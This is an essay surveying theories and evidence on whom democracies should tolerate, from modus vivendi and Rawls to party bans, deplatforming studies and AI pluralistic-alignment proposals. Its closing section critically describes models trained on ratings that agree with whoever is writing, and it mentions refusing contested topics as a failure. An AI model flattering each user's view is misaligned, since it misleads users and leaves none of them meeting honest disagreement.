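UNITA was a party to a modus vivendi in 1991 by Gaus's definition if it preferred the agreement to more fighting. It may not have been one by Horton's definition, because he excludes settlements based on serious direct threats. But both sides in Angola had armies, and it is hard to say which was threatening the other. Rawls would not call such a peace just, though he thought people who first accepted a peace out of exhaustion might come to value it on principle. Mouffe would want the fighters to become election candidates, which the 1991 agreement tried to achieve.

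Later events support the modus vivendi theorists' attention to power. UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, died in battle in February 2002. The weakened movement signed a ceasefire within weeks and became the main opposition party. No one had to persuade it about equality first. A Rawlsian could fairly answer that years of peaceful politics may since have given its members better reasons to keep the peace. We cannot tell from the ceasefire alone whether this happened.

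The tolerant minority has the opposite problem, like group C in the bargaining example. Rawls's theory treats it best, because its claim to fair terms does not depend on its power to harm others. *Instability and Modus Vivendi* defends modus vivendi by conceding that its settlements are unstable, and arguing that they are therefore no more likely than liberal arrangements to lock in injustice. This is a good reply for a group that may grow stronger and reopen the bargain, but it offers nothing to one that will always be weak. Agonists would let the minority compete politically, but that right is worth much less to a group that always loses.

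The oppressed group shows why aims matter as well as methods. Badano and Nuti count the group as reasonable if it wants equal rights for everyone, even when it blocks roads. Horton can include it too, because he thinks civil disobedience is usually compatible with accepting a regime's legitimacy. If the group takes up arms, he would have to say either that it has left the settlement or that it was never part of one because the state ruled it by force. He could say the same about a movement that took up arms to dominate others. To distinguish the two, he would need to compare their aims, but his theory gives him little basis for doing so because it is meant to include people with very different aims.

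### Belief, conduct or power

Modus vivendi theorists test mainly conduct and power, while political liberals and Mouffe also test what people are committed to.

Evidence could move someone from one test to another. If groups with intolerant creeds usually left others alone after winning power, a political liberal would have less reason to worry about creeds. A modus vivendi theorist would have to take beliefs more seriously if groups that kept the peace only out of prudence usually broke it once they grew stronger, while similarly strong groups that supported it on principle kept it. UNITA alone cannot settle this, because we would need to compare groups that gained similar amounts of power but had different reasons for accepting peace.

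No such study could show that power is the right basis for a person's claims. That question needs an argument, and the case of the powerless minority provides a simple one against power as the basis. Anyone who thinks that giving this minority nothing wrongs it already believes it has a claim that does not come from its power. A modus vivendi theorist can resist this argument only by denying that the minority is wronged, or by saying that political theory should not try to correct every wrong.

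### Reasons for those outside

Political philosophers who defend public reason disagree about what a state owes to people who reject its basic principles. Wong attributes to Quong and Stephen Macedo the common view that the state owes the religiously unreasonable a justification but need not find one they accept. He says Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier go further and hold that a law is illegitimate if such people reject it for religious reasons. Clayton and Stevens take a position in between, holding that public reasons are enough to make a law legitimate but that believers should also hear religious reasons for it.

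According to Gentile's *Modus vivendi liberalism, practice-dependence and political legitimacy*, McCabe wants to justify liberalism to more people than Rawls does, including the illiberal and the sceptical, with an argument they cannot reasonably reject. It is unclear how much this adds to Rawls's approach. The argument fails with a persecutor who can reasonably reject equality, and if he cannot, the word "reasonably" is excluding his objection much as Rawls's definition did.

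If a religious objection could make a law illegitimate, a man who believes God wants heretics punished would control whether the law protects them from him. This seems a decisive reason not to give him a veto, but not a reason to refuse to talk to him. Persuading someone who thinks talking is pointless would take evidence that religious arguments change believers' minds, or at least make them less likely to use force. Clayton and Stevens's proposal depends on religious arguments having such effects, although they would consider the law legitimate even if every such conversation failed. They also accept that offering religious arguments makes political liberalism partly a comprehensive doctrine, which is a serious concession for a theory that Rawls designed to avoid taking sides on religion.

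### A moral line or a political one

Rawls draws his line on moral grounds, while Mouffe insists that hers is political. Modus vivendi theorists are harder to place. Fossen and Ferrara both object that they bring moral limits back in without justifying them, and Ferrara applies the objection to Gray and Williams too. Horton admits that his theory contains some modest moral elements, so the objection does not show that he contradicts himself, but he still needs to justify those elements.

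Mouffe's best argument for persuading a Rawlsian is that the search for consensus produces the antagonism it was supposed to prevent. If she is right, the Rawlsian should stop telling voters that they are unreasonable. He can still believe that equality is morally right, because a belief can be true even if campaigning on it is ineffective.

### Who applies the line

Under a modus vivendi, the parties to it decide whether someone has broken the terms, and each has an interest in blaming the other. Political liberals can appeal to courts and to citizens' sense of fairness. Mouffe expects the winners of earlier struggles to enforce the limits of toleration and others to challenge those limits. Kach's exclusion from the 1988 Israeli election fits both descriptions, since a committee made up mostly of representatives of rival parties barred the party and the Supreme Court upheld the decision.

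Someone who trusts judges with this decision should want to know how often they refuse when a government asks them to exclude its critics. If they almost never refuse, Mouffe's suspicion looks justified. If they often refuse, even when the critics are unpopular, she should accept that a court appointed by political winners can still be a useful check. The answer also matters to a modus vivendi theorist because armed groups are more likely to give up their weapons if they expect someone other than their former enemies to decide whether they have kept the peace.

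## What may be done to those outside, and whether it works

A democracy that sees a party or movement as a danger can ban it, argue with it, keep it out of coalitions or leave it alone. Philosophers disagree about which of these responses are permissible, and political scientists have some evidence about which ones help. Many countries now face the choice. Autocracies outnumber democracies for the first time in over two decades, according to a V-Dem Institute report cited in *Democratic Self-Defense* (Blog of the APA, 2025).

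### Militant democracy and its critics

Karl Loewenstein, a German jurist who had emigrated to the United States, coined the term "militant democracy". In *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I* (1937), he described fascism as a universal movement that had already overtaken much of Europe. He thought fascists had found a way to use a democracy's freedoms to legally build the means to end it. He saw little point in arguing with them, because they won support by stirring up emotion. He argued that democracies should instead ban private militias, political uniforms and subversive parties, and accept limits on speech and assembly while the danger lasted.

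The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen drew the opposite conclusion from the same events. He held that a democracy must not interfere with political competition, even to save itself from its most determined enemies. He kept this view even after the Nazis persecuted him as a Jew.

According to The Loop's *Democratising militant democracy?*, later theorists gave Loewenstein's idea the democratic justification it had lacked, mostly by narrowing it. They defend only the minimum that makes a country democratic and leave everything else open to politics. For the Dutch theorist Bastiaan Rijpkema, that minimum is self-correction, the ability of citizens to revoke earlier decisions. On this test, a party that wants to leave the European Union may campaign freely, because a later majority could rejoin. Kach's plan to strip non-Jews of citizenship seems to fail the test, since the people it harmed could no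 longer vote to reverse it. The test is less helpful to a minority whose opponents would close its places of worship but let it keep the vote, because that decision could be revoked, even if this might take a very long time.

Alexander Kirshner, in *A Theory of Militant Democracy* (2014), starts from the claim that even opponents of democracy have a legitimate interest in taking part in it. The state may restrict them to protect other people's ability to take part, but not to bring about a better society, and it must answer for the harm its restrictions cause. Quong, by contrast, thinks that no right protects an unreasonable aim, so a justified ban on a party takes nothing from its members that they were entitled to keep. On Kirshner's view, the members do lose something they were entitled to, which gives the state a reason to choose the mildest restriction available and lift it as soon as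 it can.

Anthoula Malkopoulou and Ludvig Norman object to the whole approach. In *Three Models of Democratic Self-Defence*, they accuse militant democrats of an "exclusionary elitism". Loewenstein distrusted the masses, and party bans let judges and officials decide which options voters may have. Malkopoulou and Norman think Kelsen's procedural model avoids this fault but is too detached from social conditions to explain what keeps a democracy stable. They favour a social model, which keeps political participation open and tries to remove the deprivation that makes extremists attractive.

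The social model goes back to Hermann Heller, a legal theorist of the Weimar Republic. *Hermann Heller on Democratic Self-Defence* (Malkopoulou 2022) presents him as a critic of Carl Schmitt who saw an autocratic logic in restricting participation in the name of liberty. His followers today would respond to a growing far-right party by providing housing and jobs before they considered a court case. This seems sensible, but it works slowly, and comfortable people vote for such parties too. Badano and Nuti object on Rawlsian grounds that reasonable citizens disagree about how far to redistribute wealth, so a political liberal can require a social minimum but cannot impose an egalitarian programme merely because it might weaken extremists.

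A state can act against a dangerous party without banning it, as Greece did with Golden Dawn. *Three Models of Democratic Self-Defence: The Greek Case* applies the three models to this violent and racist party, which entered parliament in 2012. After a supporter murdered the musician Pavlos Fyssas in 2013, prosecutors charged the party's leaders under ordinary criminal law. Voters removed the party from parliament in 2019, and in 2020 a court convicted the leaders of running a criminal organisation. No one had to decide whether racists may stand for election, but the prosecution was possible only because the party's members had committed crimes.

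### Three tiers of containment

Badano and Nuti accept some legal repression but want to postpone it. Their account of containment has three tiers, each with its own trigger.

| Trigger | Who acts | Permitted or required measures |
|---|---|---|
| None; these measures are always allowed | The state | School curricula and similar ways of promoting equal citizenship |
| Support for liberal democracy is weakening | Citizens, parties and cities | Persuasion, new political programmes and local initiatives |
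| A real threat to existing institutions, after milder measures have failed | The state | Restrictions on rights, including party bans |

Philosophers distinguish harsh containment, meaning coercive state measures such as hate speech bans, from soft containment, in which citizens try to talk others out of hateful views. *Can Rawlsian Containment of Hateful Viewpoints Be Effective?* uses an example from Quong to show that protecting someone's basic rights is neither. Police who stop the Ku Klux Klan from lynching a Black man are protecting his basic rights, and they would have to do so even if the Klan were tiny and posed no danger to the state. Containment aims instead to limit the spread of the Klan's views.

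The case for trying softer means before coercion rests on the value of equal rights. Badano and Nuti, in *Under Pressure*, agree with Quong that the state may coerce a mobilised group that can overthrow the constitutional order. But they argue that a society does not take equal rights seriously if it sets a high threshold for restricting them and then waits for someone to cross it, when it could have tried to avoid having to restrict them.

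Badano and Nuti expect the threat of restrictions to push people towards extremist groups, although someone might argue that it prevents extremism by frightening them away. They cite Carol Swain's research, as reported by the philosopher Robert Talisse, which found that American white supremacists had mobilised because they felt rejected by the state and mainstream society. They also rely on Cass Sunstein's argument that people who talk only to those who agree with them tend to become more extreme. Both points are plausible, although members of a despised group may describe themselves as rejected whatever first drew them to it.

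Suppose a government ignores a movement for ten years, and the movement becomes strong enough to seize power. Under the requirement to try softer means first, a ban would not be fully justified if nobody had tried persuasion, and the minority that the movement threatens would seem to lose protection because of its government's laziness. Badano and Nuti can reply that the state may still act, but that it has wronged the movement's members by leaving itself no better option. This reply is reasonable, and it makes the requirement more a criticism of past governments than a limit on the present one.

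The trigger for the middle tier is harder to defend. Badano and Nuti's examples of warning signs include several years of steady growth in support for right-wing populists and invitations to join coalition governments, which are also ordinary signs that a party is doing well. *Can Rawlsian Containment of Hateful Viewpoints Be Effective?* observes that Rawls set a much higher bar for a serious threat, and that special measures depend on someone's ability to identify threats in a nonpartisan way. A low bar would be alarming if it allowed the state to close a newspaper, but it matters less when it only obliges people to argue with their friends.

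### Pressure from friends, parties and cities

The duty of pressure requires reasonable citizens to challenge the unreasonable people they know, such as relatives and colleagues, and try to change their minds. It is a moral duty that the state must not enforce. Citizens do not have to respond to every unreasonable remark, but those who hardly ever respond are at fault.

Badano and Nuti designed the duty for people who do not realise that they are unreasonable. Unlike neo-Nazis, who know they want to overthrow the liberal order, many supporters of right-wing populism believe they are defending it, often against Muslims, whom they regard as unable to live by its values. These supporters usually do not derive their political opinions from a religion or philosophy, so Badano and Nuti see little use in the theological arguments that Clayton and Stevens recommend for believers like Ian.

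They suggest rhetoric instead, and illustrate it with a conversation between Francesca and her friend Marco, a supporter of Italy's Lega Nord. Marco comes from an antifascist family, so she can tell him that his party's views resemble fascism. He condemns Saudi Arabia for forbidding Christians to worship in public, so she can ask why he wants to stop Muslims from building a mosque in Milan. He is a Catholic, so she can mention that Pope Francis stressed what Islam and Christianity have in common. Each of these appeals starts from something Marco already accepts, though none proves him wrong. She must also listen to him, and be ready to find that he is right about unemployment or inequality.

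The analogy with Saudi Arabia seems the most promising of the three because it gives Marco something to think about. Calling him a fascist is much riskier. Badano and Nuti cite the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, who found that the label "male chauvinist" could change men's behaviour. But a label has that effect only if the person cares what the speaker thinks of them. Mouffe would expect many voters in Marco's position to conclude that people like Francesca despise them.

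Badano and Nuti (2023), in *Public Reason, Partisanship and the Containment of the Populist Radical Right*, argue that mainstream parties have their own duty to develop new programmes that could win voters back without borrowing any exclusionary message. They admire how Italy's Partito Radicale drew voters' attention to the major parties' control over public appointments in the 1970s and 1980s, partly by denouncing the system as "partitocracy" and comparing it to the commission that led the Sicilian mafia. A conservative party and a socialist party could each do this and reach different voters. Badano and Nuti also want cities to refuse to cooperate with central governments that violate basic rights, and to practise equal citizenship locally. They have a good reason for involving so many people outside central government, since the unreasonable may be running it by the time a threat is serious.

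Two reviews of their book appeared in the autumn of 2025. Oza (2025), in *Gabriele Badano and Alasia Nuti, Politicizing Political Liberalism*, opens with critics' view that Rawls left oppression and power out of his theory. The book therefore has to overcome the doubt that his theory has much to offer people facing authoritarians.

Vallier (2025), in *Gabriele Badano and Alasia Nuti*, considers the book an important contribution but thinks its remedies could make matters worse. People rarely accept that they are unreasonable, so citizens who press them may seem bossy and condescending and may wrongly dismiss fair objections. He also argues that the duty achieves little if only some people fulfil it, and may backfire if they do so inconsistently. His main example is the COVID-19 pandemic. In his view, officials silenced debate about lockdowns and the origin of the virus, critics of policy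 were socially excluded, and populist movements grew stronger.

The example supports only part of Vallier's objection. A city that restricts religious services is using the law, which Badano and Nuti would allow only in extreme circumstances, and officials who silence a debate do the opposite of what Francesca does when she listens to Marco. Vallier is more persuasive about the social exclusion of sceptics, because a duty to press people can easily become an excuse to shun them. He says studies favour institutional reform over confrontation but does not name any, and Badano and Nuti do not present any test of the duty of pressure either.

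### Germany's party bans

Germany has the best-known legal version of militant democracy. Article 21 of its constitution makes a party unconstitutional if its aims or its supporters' behaviour show that it seeks to undermine or abolish the free democratic order. Only the Federal Constitutional Court can ban a party. For a national party, either chamber of parliament or the federal government must apply for the ban, and two thirds of the judges on the responsible panel must agree.

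The court first used this power in 1952, when it banned the Socialist Reich Party and cancelled its seats. Former Nazis had founded the party, and it had won 11% of the vote in Lower Saxony in 1951. In 1956 the court banned the Communist Party, which had won only 2.2% in the previous federal election. The judges held that a party could be banned only if it took an actively aggressive stance towards the constitution's principles as well as rejecting them. They did not require the party to have a realistic chance of success.

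The court added that requirement in 2017, when it refused to ban the National Democratic Party (NPD). It found that the NPD wanted to replace the constitutional order with a state based on an ethnically defined people and was working towards this, but that there was no weighty evidence it could succeed. The party had about 6,000 members, had won 1.3% in the 2013 federal election and no longer sat in any state parliament. Parliament then amended the constitution to let the court cut off public funding to such parties, and in 2024 the court did this to the NPD, by then called Die Heimat, for six years.

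The 1956 judgment is closer to Quong, because it let the state act against a party's aims without waiting for danger. The 2017 judgment moves towards Rawls's rule for the intolerant sect, although Rawls would have required a constitutional crisis, which is far more than a possibility of success. The new test spares parties too weak to do harm. It also means that the state can ban a party only when the party has so many voters that a ban would deprive a large part of the electorate of its choice.

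The far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) raises this difficulty. It won 20.8% in the federal election of February 2025, or more than ten million votes, so it is clearly strong enough to matter, and the dispute is about its aims. Badano and Nuti trace a heated debate about a ban to a 2023 study by the German Institute for Human Rights, whose author thought the conditions for one could be met. In January 2025 the Bundestag debated a cross-party motion to apply for a ban, but its term ended without a vote. In May the domestic intelligence agency classified the whole party as a confirmed extremist organisation, citing its ethnic idea of the German people, then suspended the label within days while a court considered the party's challenge. The label makes surveillance easier but does not remove anyone from the ballot. In June the Social Democrats voted to prepare for a ban application.

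The early bans are weak evidence about whether banning works. After the Socialist Reich Party was banned, no similar party did as well for more than a decade, but the German economy was booming and other parties were absorbing its voters. The Communists had already lost most of their support before they were banned in 1956. The authorities went on to prosecute thousands of people for communist activity, which is a lot of harm to do for the sake of removing a party that was already failing.

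Elsewhere, banned movements have come back stronger. Turkey's Constitutional Court closed the Islamist Welfare Party in 1998 and its successor in 2001. Politicians from the same movement then founded the AKP, which won the 2002 election with 34% of the vote. This may show that bans fail, or that the bans led the movement to moderate its programme. The second reading is less reassuring because the AKP later became more authoritarian.

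Citing campaign irregularities, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the 2024 presidential election after the far-right candidate Călin Georgescu won the first round with 23%. The authorities barred him from the repeat election in 2025. George Simion, another far-right candidate, won the first round of that election with 41% but lost the run-off. The two men's combined share in the annulled vote had been about 37%. Exclusion kept Georgescu out of office but did not shrink his electorate. It is impossible to say how he would have done if he had been allowed to stand.

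### Isolating far-right parties

Parties can exclude a rival without using the law by refusing to govern with it, a practice known as a cordon sanitaire. This limits the rival's political power, but the rival keeps its seats and its legal rights, including freedom of speech.

In one of the longest-running examples, Belgium's other Flemish parties have refused since around 1990 to form a regional or national government with Vlaams Blok, now Vlaams Belang. The party won 24% in the Flemish election of 2004, 6% in 2014, 18% in 2019 and 23% in 2024. This cordon hardly changed, so it cannot by itself explain such large swings. It did keep the party out of those governments throughout, which may matter most to a minority the party wanted to discriminate against.

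Comparisons between countries suggest that isolating a party can make another strategy against it work. In *How Established Parties Reduce Other Parties' Electoral Support*, Joost van Spanje and Nan Dirk de Graaf (2018) studied West European elections since the Second World War and found that an established party could take votes from a challenger by copying its policies, but only if the challenger was also being shunned. Voters who want those policies then have a reason to choose a party that can carry them out.

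Werner Krause, Denis Cohen and Tarik Abou-Chadi (2023) are more pessimistic about copying a rival's positions. In *Does Accommodation Work?*, they combined election results with surveys of how voters moved between parties in 12 West European countries from 1976 to 2017. They found no evidence that tougher mainstream positions on immigration reduced support for the radical right; if anything, more voters defected to it. The two studies use different periods, parties and measures, so both may be right about their own cases. Neither can rule out that parties copy or shun a rival because they already expect it to grow.

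These findings give Mouffe some support. She wanted the left to compete for far-right voters without adopting the far right's answer to their problems, and the later study suggests that adopting it does not help. The findings also give some support to the duty to develop new programmes that Badano and Nuti defend. But neither study tests Mouffe's claim that moral condemnation drives voters away, since a party can refuse a coalition with a rival or condemn the rival's voters without doing both. To test her claim, researchers would need to vary the condemnation while holding the refusal constant.

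There is also evidence that acceptance makes a party's views easier to express. Vicente Valentim (2021), in *Parliamentary Representation and the Normalization of Radical Right Support*, compared official election results with the votes people reported to survey interviewers. After a radical-right party entered parliament, its voters became more willing to admit having voted for it. Even if their views had not changed, this gives political liberals a reason to worry about normalisation, because people who feel free to express a view may also feel free to act on it.

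### Whether taking part moderates people

Advocates of engagement hope that people who have to win elections, make compromises and run ministries will become less extreme. Jillian Schwedler (2006) tested a version of this idea in *Faith in Moderation*, drawing on fieldwork on two Islamist parties that took part in electoral politics in the 1990s, Jordan's Islamic Action Front and Yemen's Islah. The Jordanian party worked with leftists and nationalists, argued internally about whether its faith allowed this, and gradually came to accept democratic practices and rival views. Islah joined the government but did not change in the same way. It was a looser alliance whose leaders had close ties to the regime.

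A comparison of two parties cannot establish a general law, but it does show that inclusion alone is not enough. In Jordan, the important factor seems to have been that the party had to justify cooperation to its own members. That fits Rawls's account, in which people adopt a practice for its benefits and later adjust their doctrines to match. It also suggests why a modus vivendi between leaders may never become more than that among their followers.

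Evidence from Europe is mixed. Van Spanje and Wouter van der Brug's *The Party as Pariah* (2007) found that anti-immigration parties tended to remain extreme when other parties excluded them and to moderate when other parties worked with them. However, mainstream parties are more likely to exclude a rival that shows no sign of moderating, so the extremism may have caused the exclusion. *Into the Mainstream?* (2016), a comparison of radical-right parties edited by Tjitske Akkerman, Sarah de Lange and Matthijs Rooduijn, found little lasting moderation in the parties' core policies, even among those that had been in government.

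These parties often lose votes after joining a government, at least for a time. Austria's Freedom Party fell from 27% in 1999 to 10% in 2002 after joining a coalition, but won 29% in 2024. In the Netherlands, Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom won 37 of 150 seats in 2023, entered government in 2024, brought it down in June 2025 and fell to 26 seats that October. In the same election, two smaller parties on the right, JA21 and Forum for Democracy, went from a combined 4 seats to 16. The three parties' total rose from 41 seats to 42, so governing hurt Wilders's party without reducing overall support for parties like it.

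### Spoilers in peace settlements

In a peace process, a mistake about whom to include can lead to thousands of deaths within weeks. Stephen Stedman (1997), in *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes*, defined spoilers as leaders and parties who think an emerging peace threatens their power or interests and use violence to undermine it. He distinguished three types. Limited spoilers have specific grievances, total spoilers want all power and will not change, and greedy spoilers fall between them, with demands that rise and fall with the risks. He compared peace processes in Angola, Cambodia, Mozambique and Rwanda.

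Stedman concluded that the right response depended on the type of spoiler. In Mozambique, outsiders offered the rebel movement Renamo money and recognition, and it stayed in the peace process and became an opposition party. In Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge withdrew from the settlement, and the United Nations held the 1993 election without it. Offering concessions to a total spoiler may only give it time to rearm. Stedman's scheme is useful, but he worked from very few cases and knew how they had ended. A mediator has to guess which type she is dealing with, and every armed leader has a reason to pose as one with limited demands.

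Kelly Greenhill and Solomon Major (2007) argue in *The Perils of Profiling* that a leader's type matters less than his opportunities. A greedy leader behaves like a moderate one when he is too weak to win, and a leader who looked moderate may return to war when the balance of power shifts. UNITA's history fits this account well, since it returned to war in 1992 when it had the means and made peace in 2002 when it no longer did. The bargaining example also fits, because the same party, with the same beliefs, moves in or out of a settlement as its chance of victory changes. This is the strongest evidence that modus vivendi theorists are right to pay attention to power, though it concerns armed groups and may not extend to parties that have never had an army.

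Desirée Nilsson (2008), in *Partial Peace*, examined whether a settlement fails if it leaves some rebel groups out. Using data on civil conflicts between 1989 and 2004, she found that signatories kept the peace with each other about equally well whether or not other groups stayed outside. The outsiders might go on fighting, but the signatories had usually taken that into account. This is good news for mediators, since a settlement can survive a holdout, but rather bleak for group C in the bargaining example. If even armed outsiders do little to disturb a peace between others, the stronger parties have still less reason to worry about a group with no weapons.

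### Removing groups from online platforms

Social media companies exclude people far more often than courts do, and researchers can use the companies' records to study the effects. In 2015 Reddit closed two forums, one for abusing fat people and the other for racism against Black people. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan et al., 2017) analysed over 100 million posts and comments from before and after the closures. Many of the forums' users left Reddit. Those who stayed reduced their use of hate speech by at least 80%, and the forums they moved to did not become noticeably more hateful.

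The researchers detected hate speech with a list of words typical of the closed forums, so users who switched to new insults could have seemed to improve more than they did. The study also could not show what users who left did elsewhere. To examine this, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues followed two Reddit communities, one of Donald Trump's supporters and one of self-described incels, after both had moved to their own websites (*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, 2021). The new sites had fewer active users, posts and newcomers, but signs of hostility and radicalisation increased among the Trump supporters who moved.

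In *Disrupting Hate* (2023), Daniel Thomas and Laila Wahedi studied six occasions when Facebook removed the known members of a banned hate organisation. They compared changes in the organisations' audiences with changes in the audiences of similar groups. After the removals, audience members on average saw and produced less hateful content. Those closest to the removed members reacted with hostility at first, but later became less engaged too. Thomas and Wahedi worked for Facebook's parent company, which gave them data that outsiders lack and an interest in the result. They could not observe what these people did on other sites.

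When a platform disappears, fringe sites can absorb much of its traffic. Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a network popular with the American far right, after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. In *Deplatforming Did Not Decrease Parler Users' Activity on Fringe Social Media*, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) used browsing data from a panel of more than 100,000 American desktop users. They found that Parler's users turned to similar sites and that their total activity on fringe sites did not fall.

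These studies suggest that removing a group reduces its reach and makes recruitment harder, but that some of the people who follow it elsewhere become more extreme. This fits Badano and Nuti's distinction between people who knowingly reject liberal democracy and people who reject it without realizing it. Casual followers may stop paying attention to the group, while committed ones look for it elsewhere. But the studies measure posts and visits, not whether anyone gave up a belief or refrained from violence. Losing an account is also much milder than losing the right to speak.

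### Effects and entitlements

*Can Rawlsian Containment of Hateful Viewpoints Be Effective?* finds no substantial evidence about containment in liberal states whose stability is under serious threat. It proposes comparing measures by counting the people who visibly spread hateful views before and after each measure, and the people whom the measure directly or indirectly exposes to containment. Suppose 10,000 people openly spread hatred of a minority. A speech ban reduces their number to 6,000 but applies to the whole population. A campaign of personal persuasion reduces it to 8,000 and reaches only 50,000 of their acquaintances. The ban produces the larger immediate reduction, but if many law-abiding citizens come to think it unjust, it may weaken the loyalty that keeps the institutions stable.

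This comparison is fair to both kinds of containment because it counts their effects on everyone, but it requires a judgement about how much each effect matters. The ban leaves 2,000 fewer people spreading hatred, and someone has to decide how much restriction of everybody else's speech that justifies. Kirshner and Quong could accept every number in the example and still disagree, because they disagree about whether the 10,000 had a right to speak.

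The evidence also doesn't show who should bear the risk of mistakes. If a state waits for proof that a party is dangerous, the minority the party threatens bears the risk, but if the state acts early, the risk falls on people who might never have harmed anyone. Better forecasts would make both mistakes rarer without showing which is worse. Rawls would accept more danger to avoid suppressing political speech, whereas Quong would act sooner. A modus vivendi theorist would probably ask which policy the groups involved could live with, although the threatened minority may not be consulted.

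## Where AI developers and pluralist alignment proposals draw the line

A court asked to ban a party can study its programme and many years of its conduct. An AI system usually has only a single conversation to judge from, and may not know who is writing or why. Its developers therefore have to decide in advance how it should treat intolerant users. Some researchers have proposed ways to build systems that serve people with opposed values, a goal they call pluralistic alignment. ("Alignment" is the effort to make AI systems act on human intentions or values.) Companies have also published rules for their own systems. Nearly all of these researchers and companies set a limit somewhere, though few say much about whom it leaves out.

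### Managing conflict instead of sharing values

The proposal closest to modus vivendi and agonism comes from Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they write in their own names. They question what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would eventually agree on a single ethics. They find it in Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. They ask what AI safety would look like without the axiom, but do not claim to refute it. They compare it to Euclid's parallel axiom, which geometers can replace and still have a consistent geometry.

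Leibo and colleagues argue that courts, legislatures, negotiation and habits of compromise hold societies together, so designers should ask how people can live together instead of looking for values that everyone shares. In their view, a system fails when it behaves inappropriately for its setting. A mildly offensive joke may be fine from a comedy-writing assistant but unacceptable from a technical support assistant. Leibo and colleagues want systems to have more information about their context and to keep learning from approval and disapproval. They would also let communities shape the norms of the systems they use, and divide authority among users, app developers, platforms and regulators.

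Leibo and colleagues cite Chantal Mouffe's essay on agonistic pluralism for the claim that a society can be stable despite disagreements it will never resolve. But they require less agreement than Mouffe, whose adversaries share an allegiance to liberty and equality. They think order can also rest on self-interest, coercion or habit, with people merely behaving as if they agreed. This is closer to a modus vivendi, though more permissive than John Horton's version, which excludes settlements that rest on serious threats.

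They discuss limits in only a few sentences. They deny that "anything goes", because coexistence often depends on shared procedures and on condemning extreme acts such as war crimes. Communities may customise their systems "while respecting broader societal constraints". If many specialised systems are built from one general model, the company that provides the model would maintain "fundamental safety guardrails".

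These limits leave most hard cases open. Few chatbot users are planning a war crime. The constraints of the surrounding society vary, and in a country that punishes apostasy they might require a system to refuse to help the person who needs protection. Leibo and colleagues also do not say what makes a group a community with a right to customise. They mention trade unions and religious groups, but an ethnic-nationalist club also has members, norms and penalties for breaking them. The elders of a withdrawn religious community might want a tutoring system that teaches girls to defer to men. The elders may speak for the community, but a girl who disagrees needs someone outside it to overrule them. A platform or regulator could do so if it had the authority, but the proposal does not say which authority takes precedence.

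Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) give a longer account of the same theory in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They trace norms to established patterns of social approval and disapproval, and acknowledge that these patterns can stabilise bad behaviour too. A system that learned from disapproval would learn most from people who can make their disapproval felt. Group C in the bargaining example, which nobody needs to please, might have as little influence on the system as on the settlement between A and B.

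Leibo and colleagues also think that even minimal ethical constraints carry the assumptions of the culture in which they were written, which would include their own guardrails. They could reply, as Mouffe would, that a line can be worth defending even though it is political. They already say that particular political systems, such as liberal democracies, uphold the condemnation of extreme acts for practical reasons. This reply is consistent, but it offers little to a minority whose society does not uphold that condemnation.

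They are firmer about power, and think the main danger is that one person, group or AI system will become powerful enough to dominate the rest. On this view, an intolerant group would become a serious problem when it grew strong, which resembles John Rawls's rule for the intolerant sect. The later papers listed in *A Guide to the Theory of Appropriateness Papers* take up rationality, status and AI personhood, not which communities should qualify.

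### From reasonable people to reasonable answers

Most technical work on pluralism uses a vocabulary introduced by Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. They distinguished three kinds of pluralistic model. Suppose someone asks whether members of an ethnic minority should keep the right to vote:

- An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable.
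- A steerable model answers from a chosen perspective, which could be a religion, a philosophy or, if its developers allow it, ethnic nationalism.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. This is useful for trying out a survey before putting it to real people.

Sorensen and colleagues saw that each kind of pluralist model needs a limit. Developers may not want a model that anyone can steer towards hate speech, and a model that copies a population's opinions will repeat the harmful ones in proportion to their popularity. They suggested that limiting the model that copies a population to reasonable answers might help, but which opinions this would exclude depends largely on what "reasonable" means.

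"A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment" defines the Overton window for a question as the set of reasonable answers to it. A model is Overton-pluralistic if its response covers exactly those answers. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. Developers may add further restrictions, for safety or other reasons.

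Sorensen and colleagues cite Rawls as a theorist of pluralism, but their test of reasonableness differs from his. Rawls asked whether people would offer others fair terms as equals, whereas their test is based on evidence and popularity. One way they propose to apply it is to survey a population and set a minimum level of support. In a survey of 1,000 people with a 10% minimum, 700 might say that everyone should keep the vote, 250 that a minority group should lose it, and 50, all from that group, that everyone should keep the vote and the group should also have reserved seats in parliament. Taking away the group's vote would count as a reasonable answer, with 25% support, but reserved seats would not, with 5%. Rawls would exclude the first proposal however many people supported it, and could accept the second as a fair subject for debate.

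A developer can correct this result by ruling out answers that deny people equal citizenship. The moral part of Rawls's boundary would then come from the developer's added restriction rather than the definition. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that such choices may be subjective or arbitrary, but offer no principle for making them.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, object that all three definitions describe a model's answers as a whole, while each user sees only the answers to his own messages. Models trained on human ratings tend to agree with whoever is writing. Suppose 500 users want the minority to lose its right to vote, 500 want it to keep that right, and the model agrees with all of them. Its answers are balanced overall, but no user has encountered disagreement.

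Vishwarupe and colleagues want a model to acknowledge the limits of any view it expresses, bring out conflicts with other reasonable views, and change its position only for principled reasons, not because the user insists. Refusal does not meet this standard, because a model that refuses to discuss a contested claim "has declined to participate". Neither flattery nor refusal gives an intolerant user an argument against his view. Vishwarupe and colleagues still rely on the idea of a reasonable view, and they recognise that people will dispute which reasons count as principled.

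### Approximating neutrality

If Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) are right, developers cannot avoid these judgements by making a system politically neutral. They argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no system can be completely neutral, because a moderate answer is also a political position, silence helps whichever side is already stronger, and the ideal of neutrality itself favours tolerance and civility. They propose that developers approximate neutrality instead, and they compare eight ways to do so.

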